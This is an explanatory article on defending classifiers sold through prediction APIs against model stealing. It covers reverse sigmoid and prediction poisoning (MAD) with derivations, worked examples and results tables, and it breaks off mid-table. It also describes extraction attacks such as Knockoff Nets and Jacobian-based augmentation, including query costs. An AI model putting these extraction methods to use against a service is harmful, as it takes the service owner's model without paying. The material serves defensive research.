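# Perturbing a classifier's output probabilities to defend against model stealing

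## Why would a service return deliberately altered probabilities?

Model stealing, or model extraction, means building a working copy of a machine learning model by sending it inputs and training on its answers. The usual target is a classifier that a company sells access to through a web interface. One family of defences keeps the interface open but alters the probabilities it returns. These defences aim to change the probabilities enough to spoil the copy, but too little to cause problems for paying customers. Researchers published the founding work on these defences between 2018 and 2024 and tested it mostly on image classifiers.

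A classifier sorts inputs into K fixed classes. Given a photograph, a bird classifier computes one probability for each species it covers. These probabilities are nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. Together they form the probability vector y, and the class with the highest probability is the top label. With three classes, y might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), where the first class is the top label.

Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell this kind of prediction by the query. Customers see only the inputs and outputs, not the model's architecture or parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this secrecy as some protection in itself. However, the outputs can still expose the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML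 all returned probabilities along with the label, and that Amazon gave them to 16 significant digits. Honest customers can use such probabilities, for instance to pass doubtful cases to a human, but the same probabilities are even more useful to someone trying to steal the model.

The motive is often money. Building a good classifier takes labelled data, expert time and computing, and a customer who can copy it stops paying per query. A copy of a spam or malware filter also lets its holder work out at leisure what will get past the original. The literature has no standard names for the two models involved. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists a dozen names for the copy alone, including substitute, surrogate, knockoff and clone. Here, the target model is the classifier behind the interface, and the copy model is the one the attacker trains on its outputs.

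### Why probabilities teach more than labels

The simplest case is logistic regression, a two-class model that Tramèr and colleagues found on every service they reviewed. It has a weight vector w with d entries and a constant β, and for an input x it returns the probability

f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The attacker knows both x and f(x), because they chose the input and paid for the output. Applying the inverse of σ to both sides gives w·x + β = σ⁻¹(f(x)), which is a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters. So d + 1 independent queries determine the whole model, however much data it was trained on. The models in the experiments took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

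If the service returns only the label, each answer reveals which side of the decision boundary x lies on but not how far away the boundary is, so the attacker has to locate the boundary by repeated search. This took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. For the multiclass version of the same model, the attack took about 260 queries with probabilities and about 26,000 with only labels, 100 times as many.

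These ratios come from small models that an attacker can solve fairly easily. They do not carry over to deep image classifiers, where an attacker often loses little by ignoring the probabilities.

### The theft, step by step

An attacker steals a deep network by training a copy of it, because the network has too many parameters to solve for as a system of equations. The VGG-16 networks common in this literature have more than 100 million. The attack has two phases, which sometimes overlap. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) describes them as follows.

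1. **Querying.** The attacker sends a collection of inputs, the query set, to the target model and stores each one with the probability vector that comes back.
2. **Training.** The attacker takes a network F with parameters w and adjusts w until F gives roughly the same answers on the stored inputs.

The second phase needs a measure of how wrong the copy is, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. For one input x with returned vector y it is

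L(w) = − Σₖ yₖ log F(x; w)ₖ,

where F(x; w)ₖ is the probability that the copy gives to class k. The loss is large when the copy gives a low probability to a class that the target rated highly. Training reduces it by moving w a small step in the direction of −∇L, the direction of steepest descent. The returned numbers yₖ do not depend on w, so the gradient passes straight through the sum:

−∇L = Σₖ yₖ ∇ log F(x; w)ₖ = Gᵀy.

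G is a matrix with one row per class and one column per parameter of the copy. Row k is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the copy's log-probability for class k on this input. For the answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the update is 0.7 times the first row plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. If the attacker has only the top label, the answer becomes (1, 0, 0) and the update is the first row.

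This expression is linear in the returned vector, and gradient-based defences depend on that. If the service returns y + δ instead of y, the update becomes Gᵀy + Gᵀδ, where the extra term Gᵀδ shifts all of the copy's parameters. An honest customer never computes a gradient from the answer, so the extra term affects only someone who is training a model on it.

When the copy's output equals the returned vector, the update is Σₖ F(x; w)ₖ ∇ log F(x; w)ₖ, which is the gradient of the sum of the copy's probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and this input no longer changes the copy's weights. Training therefore draws the copy towards whatever probabilities the service returned, whether or not the service altered them.

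The defender cannot compute G directly because it depends on the parameters of the copy, which are on the attacker's machine. The defender has to estimate G from a stand-in model and hope that the estimate is close enough.

### What the attacker sends

The attacker needs inputs, and usually cannot get the ones that the target model learned from. Two families of attack deal with this differently.

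The first attack uses natural images from an unrelated collection. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) named this attack and gave it its standard form in *Knockoff Nets*. Their attacker does not know the target's training data, its architecture or what its output classes mean. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) states that this attacker receives a complete probability vector for every query, has no limit on computing, and can start the copy from a publicly available pretrained network.

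It is a little surprising that a classifier can be copied using mostly unrelated pictures. The 2019 experiments took a classifier of 200 bird species with 76.5% accuracy and sent it 60,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a large general photo collection that shares about 1% of its classes with the bird list. The copy reached 68.0% accuracy on real test photographs of birds, even though most of those species were missing from its training pictures. Many of the stored pairs of pictures and outputs made no sense to a human, because the target could only assign probabilities to bird species, whatever the picture showed, but they still contained enough information about the target's behaviour to train the copy.

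For comparison, Orekondy and colleagues also queried a target with its own training images. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects in 256 classes, the copy scored 82.6% against the target's 78.8%. They attribute this to the regularizing effect of training on probabilities instead of labels alone. With ImageNet pictures, the copy scored 75.4%, and an adaptive version of the attack, which learns which kinds of picture to send, raised that only to 76.2%. They also copied a commercial service that recognizes facial characteristics, for about $30 in queries.

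The other family grows synthetic images from a few real ones. It comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, whose attacker starts with a small seed set, for instance ten images of each handwritten digit, and then repeats a short loop:

- query the target on every image in the current set;
- train the copy on the answers;
- for each image x, make a new one, x + λ·sgn(J), and add it to the set.

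J is the gradient, with respect to the image's pixels, of the copy's output for the class that the target assigned. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, and λ sets the size of the step. The new images lie in directions where the copy's output is changing, and each round can double the set. This method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA). The loop matters because the copy learned nothing useful when Papernot and colleagues tried random noise as queries.

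JBDA had a different purpose from Knockoff Nets. Papernot and colleagues wanted a rough map of the target's decision boundaries so they could craft images that would fool the target, and they state that the method does not aim for an accurate copy. Their original version used only labels, and MetaMind, an online service, misclassified 84.24% of the images they crafted. JBDA is less effective for stealing accuracy. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that it succeeds only on small datasets. The same paper describes a newer type of attack that needs no images because a second network generates all of its inputs, but it requires millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

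These methods differ in how much data they assume the attacker already has. JBDA assumes a few images like those the target trained on. Knockoff Nets assumes none, so most of its queries are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the target's training data. According to *D-ADD* (2025), attackers typically have little or no access to the training data, which makes the second situation the common one. But some do have access, and they have less need for out-of-distribution queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) gave attackers a number of queries equal to the size of the original training set and varied how much they knew about the true data. The more they knew, the less they gained by adding out-of-distribution images. A defence that relies on detecting such inputs therefore does little against an attacker who already has suitable data.

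Knockoff Nets remains the standard attack to defend against. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses two test attacks, Knockoff Nets and plain training on the returned probabilities.

### How well theft works when nobody defends

In 2020, Orekondy and colleagues attacked six undefended image classifiers with 50,000 queries each, and their results are the baseline for much of what follows. At Google's minimum 2016 price of $0.50 per thousand queries, 50,000 queries would cost $25. JB-self and JB-top3 are later variants of JBDA that compute the step differently. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and each copy was tested on the same images as its target.

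| Target model | Target | Knockoff Nets | JBDA | JB-self | JB-top3 | Images sent by Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 87.3 | handwritten letters |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.0 | 69.2 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 68.7 | handwritten characters |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 92.0 | 78.7 | 28.6 | 20.7 | 73.8 | CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 72.2 | 51.9 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 39.2 | CIFAR-10 |
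| CUB200 (birds) | 80.4 | 65.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 21.5 | ImageNet |
| Caltech256 (everyday objects) | 80.0 | 74.6 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 29.5 | ImageNet |

Knockoff Nets produces the most accurate copy in every row of the table. On MNIST the copy is nearly as accurate as the original, and on Caltech256 it keeps 93% of the target's accuracy. The seed-based attacks work fairly well on digits but mostly fail on datasets with a hundred or more classes, though JB-top3 also does well on CIFAR-10. A defence may therefore look strong against JBDA on a hard dataset only because the attack is weak there even without a defence.

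The choice of outside images seems to matter too. The copy made by Knockoff Nets retains the smallest share of the target's accuracy, about 72%, on CIFAR-100, where the attack sent only CIFAR-10 images, which cover ten classes. The 2019 experiments had suggested that almost any large and *diverse* collection would work, but CIFAR-10 is not very diverse.

The set-up favours the attacker in two ways. The copies had the same architecture as their targets, though Orekondy and colleagues found that the choice of architecture made little difference. The VGG-16 copies also started from networks already trained on ImageNet or a smaller version of it, which is realistic because anyone can download such a network.

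### What the defender wants

The defender has two conflicting aims, which are to make the attacker's copy perform poorly and to keep the answers useful to honest customers. Most of this work assumes that the defender does not know which queries are malicious or which attack is under way, and that it alters each answer independently of earlier ones. Because of this independence, an attacker gains nothing by spreading the queries over many accounts.

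Researchers measure how well a defence hinders stealing by the copy's accuracy on the target's test set. A perfect defence would reduce that accuracy to chance without changing the target's own accuracy. There are two common measures of usefulness.

**Accuracy** is the share of test inputs for which the altered probabilities rank the correct label first. It is a suitable measure for a customer who uses only the top label.

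**L1 distance** is the total change to the probabilities, Σₖ |yₖ − ỹₖ|, where ỹ is the altered vector. It ranges from 0, for no change, to 2, when the altered vector puts all its probability on classes that had none in the true vector. Some papers use total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. Defences of this type usually have a perturbation budget ε, the largest L1 distance the defender will allow on any answer.

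The two measures can disagree badly. Changing (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) moves the probabilities by an L1 distance of only 0.04 but changes the top label. Changing (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) moves them by 1.16 and keeps the top label, but the new probabilities are unreliable because they hide that the classifier was nearly certain.

The defences differ mainly in whether they can change the top label. Accuracy-preserving defences never do. The oldest defences are of this kind. They round the probabilities or return only the largest few, which barely slows a Knockoff attacker. Later ones rearrange the remaining probabilities more aggressively, but every answer still includes the target's true top label, and an attacker can train on that. Accuracy-trading defences may change some top labels to mislead the attacker, so honest customers sometimes get a wrong answer where the unaltered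 model would have been right. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still counted the balance between protection and service quality among the field's unsolved problems.

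## How does the reverse sigmoid hide confidence without changing the answer?

Reverse sigmoid is a fixed formula that a service applies to each probability vector before returning it. It lowers the probability of the top class and raises the probabilities of unlikely classes, but usually leaves the top label unchanged. Lee, Edwards and colleagues at IBM Research proposed it in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018). They wanted to make the probabilities so misleading that an attacker would have to fall back on the labels, so that theft would still be possible but would take more queries.

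### Deriving the formula

Lee and colleagues first suppose that the copy model already matches the target perfectly. Its output for an input is then the true vector y, and its cross-entropy loss on the altered answer ỹ is

L = − Σₖ ỹₖ log yₖ.

The defender wants to maximize this loss, so that further training makes even a perfect copy diverge from the target. Since −log yₖ is largest where yₖ is smallest, the most effective change moves probability to classes to which the target assigns almost none.

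There are some limits on this. The altered vector must sum to 1, the defender must be able to control the size of the change, and the top class must stay on top. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract from each probability yⱼ a term of the form

β(σ(zⱼ) − 1/2),

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in logistic regression. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so the term lies between −β/2 and β/2. The loss is greatest when zⱼ is plus infinity for the top class and minus infinity for the unlikely ones. In that case the top class loses β/2 and each unlikely class gains β/2, whatever their exact probabilities were. Lee and colleagues wanted the answers to keep some of their meaning, so they replaced the infinities with zⱼ = γσ⁻¹(yⱼ). The inverse sigmoid, σ⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)), is large and positive for y near 1, large and negative for y near 0, and zero at y = 1/2. The full formula is

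ỹⱼ = α( yⱼ − β( σ(γσ⁻¹(yⱼ)) − 1/2 ) ).

- **β** sets the size of the change. At β = 0 the service returns the true vector.
- **γ** sets how quickly the change approaches its limit of β/2 as a probability nears 0 or 1. At γ = 1 the sigmoid and its inverse cancel, and what remains is a straight line that is easy to undo. Published settings are much lower. Orekondy and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.4, for which the change is small for middling probabilities and steep near 0 and 1.
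- **α** is the normaliser. It divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

### A worked example

Take a four-class target that returns y = (0.80, 0.15, 0.0499, 0.0001), with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2.

| Class | True probability y | σ⁻¹(y) | σ(0.2·σ⁻¹(y)) | Amount subtracted | Result before α | Returned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.569 | 0.034 | 0.766 | 0.61 |
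| 2 | 0.15 | −1.73 | 0.414 | −0.043 | 0.193 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.0499 | −2.95 | 0.357 | −0.072 | 0.122 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.137 | −0.182 | 0.182 | 0.14 |

The results sum to 1.262 before normalising, so α is 1/1.262, or about 0.79. Class 1 still has the highest probability, but class 4, which had a probability near zero in the target's original output, now ranks above class 3. The L1 distance between the two vectors is 0.39.

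The loss of a perfect copy on this input rises from 0.61 to 2.04. Class 4 accounts for 1.33 of that, because the copy gives it a probability of 0.0001 and the service now returns 0.14.

The reordering happens because the curve from true probability to result is not one-to-one. With these settings, as the true probability rises from 0 to 1, the result falls from 0.25 to 0.113 (at about 0.022), climbs to 0.887 (at about 0.978), and then falls to 0.75. Any result between 0.113 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 0.887, could therefore have come from two different true probabilities. Class 4's result of 0.182, for example, could have come from 0.0001 or from about 0.136.

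All four results in the table fall in these ambiguous ranges, so an attacker who tries to invert the formula exactly has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations to consider. With K classes there are up to 2^K, which for a hundred classes is more than 10^30. Some combinations drop out because a probability vector has to sum to 1. However, the attacker does not know α either, and the candidates that survive can be very different from one another. All of these vectors come back as (0.61, 0.15, 0.10, 0.14):

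- (0.80, 0.15, 0.0499, 0.0001), the original, where class 2 is the runner-up;
- (0.8093, 0.00003, 0.0523, 0.1383), where class 4 is the runner-up and class 2 is almost impossible;
- (0.9976, 0.000002, 0.0024, 0.00001), where the target is nearly certain of class 1.

This prevents attackers from recovering the clean answer exactly, but they can make a good guess because some candidates are much more plausible than others. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) still groups reverse sigmoid with the perturbation defences that attackers try to bypass by estimating the clean answers.

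### What it did to the copies

Lee and colleagues tested the defence on five image datasets and on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative. For the image datasets, they withheld a third of the training data from the target and gave the attacker part of it, without labels. This attacker has an advantage over the one in Knockoff Nets because its queries resemble the target's training data. It sent up to 19,200 queries and trained on the returned probabilities as if they were unperturbed.

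The main measure was agreement, the share of test inputs for which the copy and the target give the same top label. The table also gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ ỹₖ ln(ỹₖ/yₖ), which is 0 for an unaltered vector and grows as the altered vector moves away from the original. The divergence is 0.95 in the worked example.

| Dataset | Classes | Target accuracy, without → with defence | Top labels the defence left unchanged | Copy's agreement, without → with defence | KL divergence |
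|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 → 0.68 | 3.27 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.40 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 2.30 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.62 → 0.37 | 2.20 |
| IMDB | 2 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.84 → 0.60 | 0.48 |

Agreement fell by at least 0.24 on every dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the copy ended up close to random guessing. But Lee and colleagues had selected for a large drop. They searched for the β and γ that distorted the answers least while still lowering the copy's accuracy by at least 20%. The finding is therefore that such settings existed for all six datasets, and that the target's own accuracy hardly changed.

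Simpler noise was less dependable than reverse sigmoid. When Lee and colleagues added random noise that kept the classes in their original order, agreement fell to 0.46 on CIFAR-10, nearly as low as with reverse sigmoid, but stayed at 0.95 on FashionMNIST, the same as without a defence.

The copies did badly even though nearly all the returned labels were right, probably because the defence leaves very little space between the top class and the rest. On MNIST it changed each of the ten probabilities by 0.17 on average, an L1 distance of about 1.7 out of a possible 2. If the target was nearly certain, as it usually is on digits, the top class came back at around 0.15 and the others averaged a little over 0.09. A copy that reproduced such vectors perfectly would also reproduce their labels, but a small error is enough to put the wrong class first.

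### When the label does change

On CIFAR-10, the defence changed 15% of the target's top labels, so it did not strictly preserve accuracy at those settings. Lee and colleagues required the top class to stay the same when they set up the problem, but their final formula is an approximation that does not enforce this.

If β is at most 1 and γ is below 1, the label does not change when the top probability is above 1/2, because the curve keeps each probability on the same side of 1/2. This is why the label never changes on a two-class problem like IMDB. With more classes, the top probability can be much lower than 1/2, and the label can change. Under the settings of the worked example, a top class with probability 0.13 gets a result of 0.177, while a class with probability 0.0001 gets a higher result of 0.182.

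These changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only two points. They affected inputs where the target was unsure, and many of the answers they replaced must have been wrong already. A smaller β avoids the problem. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) later ran reverse sigmoid with β between 0.008 and 0.21 on four image classifiers and measured no loss of accuracy on any of them.

### Confident targets

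The formula changes probabilities most when they are close to 0 or 1, so it should protect a confident classifier better than a less confident one. Lee and colleagues tested this by training four different networks on CIFAR-10 and attacking each with the defence in place.

| Target network | Target accuracy with defence | Copy accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Simple | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
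| Xception | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| MobileNet | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The accuracy gap between the target and its copy grows with the target's accuracy, which helps the defender because accurate models are the most worth protecting. But the evidence for this trend is weak, partly because a copy of a target with 22% accuracy has little room to fall when guessing gives 10%. The trend is also less clear in relative terms, since the copy of Xception kept 64% of its target's accuracy and the copy of the more accurate Simple network kept 72%. Including an undefended copy of each network would make the comparison more convincing.

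### Two countermeasures that failed

An attacker may know exactly which defence is in place, including the values of β and γ. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of using this knowledge on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can try to get around the defence by adding the same reverse sigmoid layer to the end of the copy and training until its altered outputs match the returned ones. If this worked, the network underneath the layer would have learned the true probabilities. Agreement was 0.10, the same as guessing among ten classes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the curve, which sends wrong gradients back into the copy. Class 4 in the worked example shows how this can happen. An untrained four-class copy starts near 0.25 for every class. Ignoring the normaliser, the target output for class 4 is 0.182, so training lowers the copy's underlying probability until it reaches 0.136.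 The altered output then matches the target, so training stops there, far above the true value of 0.0001.

The attacker can also replace cross-entropy with squared error, because the formula was designed specifically to inflate cross-entropy. Agreement with the original classifier was 0.18, since the attacker was still fitting the same perturbed probabilities. Training a small network to undo the perturbation raised agreement only to 0.22, while training on the top labels alone raised it to 0.78.

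### What happens to the confidence

The main cost of reverse sigmoid is that vectors drift towards the uniform one, in which every class has the same probability. Each unlikely class gains up to β/2, and these gains add up when there are many classes. Suppose the target is completely certain, so that y = (1, 0, …, 0). Before normalising, the top class gets 1 − β/2 and each of the other K − 1 classes gets β/2. The returned top probability is then

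(1 − β/2) / (1 + (K − 2)β/2).

For β = 0.5, this gives 0.50 with four classes, 0.25 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. A defender with many classes therefore has to use a much smaller β. To keep the maximal L1 distance near 1, Tang and colleagues set β to 0.21 for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 0.02 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.008 for Caltech256.

IBM applied for a patent on the idea in September 2017, and *Protecting cognitive systems from model stealing attacks* (Lee, Molloy and Su, 2021) describes an early version with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. These settings lower a probability of 1.0 to 0.75 before normalising, and with ten classes, normalising lowers it further to 0.25. Lee, Molloy and Su seem to overlook this second drop, because they reason that the probability would still be high at 0.75 and that an average user would start to consider an answer uncertain at 0.5.

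Orekondy and colleagues measured the drift towards uniform probabilities on MNIST using entropy, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 3.32 bits when ten classes share it equally. At an L1 distance of 1.0, vectors altered by reverse sigmoid had a mean entropy of 3.02 bits, about the same as an even split among eight classes. Their own defence, which also preserves accuracy, averaged only 1.79 bits at the same distance, about the same as an even split among three or four. So the drift comes from the reverse sigmoid formula and is not an unavoidable result of changing the probabilities by that much.

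The reverse sigmoid can return a lower top probability when the classifier is more confident. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.postprocessor* includes the method with default values of β = 1.0 and γ = 0.1. With these defaults, if a ten-class classifier gives each of the nine wrong classes a probability of 0.0001, the defense returns 0.30 for the top class. If the classifier gives each wrong class 0.000001 instead, the defense returns 0.22.

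A customer who reads only the top label will rarely notice the perturbation. The defence also takes little computation. It needs no second model, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* measured 0.10 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 both with and without it. But the same paper objects to the size of the perturbation, giving the example of an autonomous vehicle that acts only when the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. A customer who sends doubtful cases to a human has the same problem, since the classifier may be 80% sure or 99.8% sure when the reported confidence is 0.61.

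## How can a returned probability vector spoil the training of a copy?

Reverse sigmoid applies the same curve to every answer, regardless of how the attacker will train on it. In 2020, Orekondy and colleagues introduced prediction poisoning, which chooses a separate change for each query. It estimates which change to the probabilities would most misdirect the copy's next training step, then shifts them as far in that direction as the perturbation budget allows. They named the method Maximizing Angular Deviation (MAD) because it measures misdirection as an angle.

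### The objective

Training on the true vector y moves the copy's weights in the direction u = Gᵀy, where G has one row per class, and training on an altered vector ỹ moves them in the direction a = Gᵀỹ. If θ is the angle between the two directions, then

cos θ = a·u / (‖a‖ ‖u‖).

MAD looks for the ỹ that maximizes the squared distance between the two directions once both have length 1:

‖ a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖ ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ).

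This is 0 when the directions agree, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite. For a small step of fixed length, the copy's loss on the true answer falls in proportion to cos θ. A step turned by 60 degrees therefore gives half the usual improvement, one turned by 90 degrees gives none, and one turned further makes the copy worse.

The returned vector has to meet these constraints:

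- its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1;
- its L1 distance from y is at most ε;
- in the variant called MAD-argmax, its top label is the same as that of y.

Plain MAD leaves out the last constraint, so it is an accuracy-trading defence. MAD-argmax is accuracy-preserving.

### Finding the vector

Standard gradient-based optimization works badly here. At ỹ = y the angle is zero and it grows in every direction, so the result depends heavily on where the search starts. Orekondy and colleagues instead try only K candidate vectors, using a stand-in model to estimate G:

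1. Compute the true vector y with the target model.
2. Feed the same input to the stand-in and compute G from its weights. The stand-in is an untrained network with random weights that never change.
3. For each class k, consider the pure vector that puts all the probability on k. Its gradient is row k of G. Measure the angle between this row and u.
4. Keep the pure vector with the largest angle, y*.
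5. Return the mixture ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α as large as the budget allows.

The L1 distance between y and the pure vector for class k is 2(1 − yₖ), so the last step sets

α = min( ε / (2(1 − yₖ)), 1 ).

When α is below 1, the chosen class's probability rises by exactly ε/2, and every other class's probability is multiplied by 1 − α.

The step-size formula in the appendix of the MAD paper has max where this one has min. With max, α would never be below 1, so the service would return the pure vector y* even when the budget was small. A budget larger than the distance from y to y* would produce negative probabilities. The line that calls the formula also mistakenly selects the α that takes the answer farthest from y*, which is α = 0, instead of farthest from y. The experiments presumably used the correct version, since the reported effects grow gradually with ε.

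### A worked example

The simplest stand-in has a single layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix and applies softmax to get probabilities. Its gradient Gᵀỹ is the outer product of ỹ − p and x, where p is the stand-in's own output. Since x is the same for every candidate, the angle between two gradients equals the angle between their vectors ỹ − p.

Suppose the stand-in outputs p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the target's true answer is y = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The true gradient is then proportional to y − p = (0.367, −0.133, −0.233). Training on the true answer would raise the copy's score for class 1 and lower the other two.

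| Pure vector | Minus p | Angle to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) | 9° |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.333, 0.667, −0.333) | 111° |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−0.333, −0.333, 0.667) | 129° |

MAD picks class 3. With a budget of ε = 0.5, α is 0.5/1.8, about 0.28, and the service returns about (0.51, 0.14, 0.35). The new gradient is proportional to (0.172, −0.189, 0.017), which is about 43 degrees away from the true one. It still raises class 1, but less than half as strongly, and it no longer lowers class 3.

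The top label is still class 1. It changes once the budget passes 0.675, but the angle does not reach 90 degrees until the L1 distance is about 0.85. On this input, MAD therefore cannot send training backwards without also changing the label the customer receives.

MAD-argmax tries candidates that split the probability equally among the top class and some set of other classes, because pure vectors for the wrong classes would break its constraint. Here it picks (0.5, 0, 0.5), and at the same budget it returns (0.575, 0.075, 0.35), which turns the gradient by 42 degrees. This is almost as much as plain MAD, but a larger budget would help MAD-argmax less than it would help plain MAD, because no vector with class 1 on top can turn this gradient by more than 69 degrees. With K classes there are 2^(K−1) candidates, far too many to try one by one when K is 100, and the published pseudocode does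 not include a way to narrow them down.

The example also shows that the solver does not always find the best answer. If MAD had mixed in class 2 instead, the same budget would have given (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) and an angle of 47 degrees. The best vector within the budget is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), at 51 degrees. MAD misses it because it ranks the classes by their angle at the corners of the space of probability vectors, while the budget stops the mixture about a quarter of the way to a corner. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) later gave an exact and faster solution to a closely related problem, and its solutions also turned the gradient further than MAD's.

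### What it did to the copies

Orekondy and colleagues tested MAD with the same six image classifiers, four attacks and 50,000 queries per attack as in their undefended baseline. Within the defence, they varied only the budget, to see how much protection they gained for each loss of accuracy.

| Target | Attack | Copy's accuracy, without → with MAD | Accuracy lost by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
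| MNIST | Knockoff Nets | 99.1% → 69.8% | under 1 point |
| MNIST | JB-top3 | 87.3% → 35.7% | under 1 point |
| CUB200 | Knockoff Nets | 65.1% → 41.9% | 2 points |

These are large reductions for a small loss of accuracy. MAD brought the copy's accuracy below 70% while lowering the target's by only about one point. Two simpler defences had to lower the target's accuracy far more to achieve the same. One added random noise to the answers, and the other used DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to protect the privacy of individual training examples.

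The paper's abstract reports that MAD multiplies the attacker's error rate by up to 85. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a copy whose errors grow 85-fold must have started below 1.2%. Of the 24 undefended copies, only the Knockoff copy of the MNIST classifier was that accurate, with an error rate of 0.9%. Multiplying that by 85 gives about 77%, which is a serious failure, but the factor is so large mainly because the starting error was so small. The MNIST error in the table grows about 34-fold. The CUB200 error grows only 1.7-fold, from 34.9% to 58.1%, even though the copy lost 23 points of accuracy.

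The budgets behind such results are large. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues consider ε values of 0.95 to 0.99 reasonable because they keep the target's accuracy within 10% of the original. The range stops just short of 1 because of how MAD mixes the probabilities. If the target is completely certain, MAD returns 1 − ε/2 for the original top class and ε/2 for the class it mixes in, so the predicted label stays the same as long as ε is below 1. At ε = 0.99, the customer receives 0.505 and 0.495 for these classes. If the target is less than about 98% sure, the same budget can change the label.

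Classifiers often give near-certain answers. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured a median top probability above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. For such a target, a budget just below 1 leaves most labels intact but turns most answers into near-ties. The near-ties probably cause much of the damage, since they leave the copy as little room for error as reverse sigmoid's flattened answers do.

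### How far the gradient turns

To check whether MAD misdirects training, Orekondy and colleagues recorded the angle between the true and altered gradients as a copy learned. In one experiment, on CIFAR-10, they gave the defence the copy's actual weights at every step, which a real defender would never have. In another, the defence used its stand-in for the copy.

| Budget ε | Mean angle using the copy's own weights | Mean angle using a stand-in |
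|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.3° |
| 0.1 | 4.4° | 2.9° |
| 0.5 | 15.9° | 17.1° |
| 1.0 | 24.9° | 37.8° |
| 2.0 | 114.7° | 76.5° |

The copy in the first column trained on one image at a time, while the copy in the second trained on batches of 64 with a higher learning rate. This difference may be why the stand-in appears to do better than the real weights at ε = 1.0. The second column still shows that a perturbation designed for one network also deflects the training of another.

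At budgets that leave the target usable, the deflection is moderate. A step turned by 24.9 degrees still makes 91% of the progress of an unaltered step of the same length, and one turned by 37.8 degrees makes 79%. The copy's test loss still fell at these budgets, but more slowly. Only at the maximum budget of 2, where MAD can replace the whole answer, did the average gradient reverse and the loss increase. In practice, then, MAD slows the copy's training and pulls it towards distorted answers, because reversing the training would require answers too inaccurate to sell.

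### Whether the gradient is worth computing

Orekondy and colleagues tested whether MAD's added complexity helps by comparing it with simplified versions. In one, the solver chose a random pure vector to mix in. In another, they replaced G with the identity matrix, so the solver maximized the angle between the probability vectors themselves instead of the angle between gradients. The random version did poorly, the identity version did slightly better, and full MAD did best.

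The identity version always mixes in the least likely class, because the cosine of the angle between y and the pure vector for class k is yₖ/‖y‖. MAD made the same choice in the one-layer example above, so its advantage in the experiment must come from something that a one-layer network with uniform output lacks. In a deep network, the rows of G can differ in length and some can point in similar directions, so the most disruptive class is not necessarily the least likely one.

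Mazeika and colleagues later ran a similar comparison and found a smaller gain for MAD. Their random baseline also mixes in a wrong class chosen at random. They used Knockoff-style attacks with two kinds of query set, one with images of the kinds of things the target recognizes and one with unrelated images. The table gives the copy's error rate, so higher numbers mean better protection. The middle columns compare the defences when each lowers the target's accuracy by one point, and the last two compare them at an average L1 distance of 0.5.

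| Target and queries | No defence | Random, 1 point lost | MAD, 1 point lost | Random, L1 of 0.5 | MAD, L1 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
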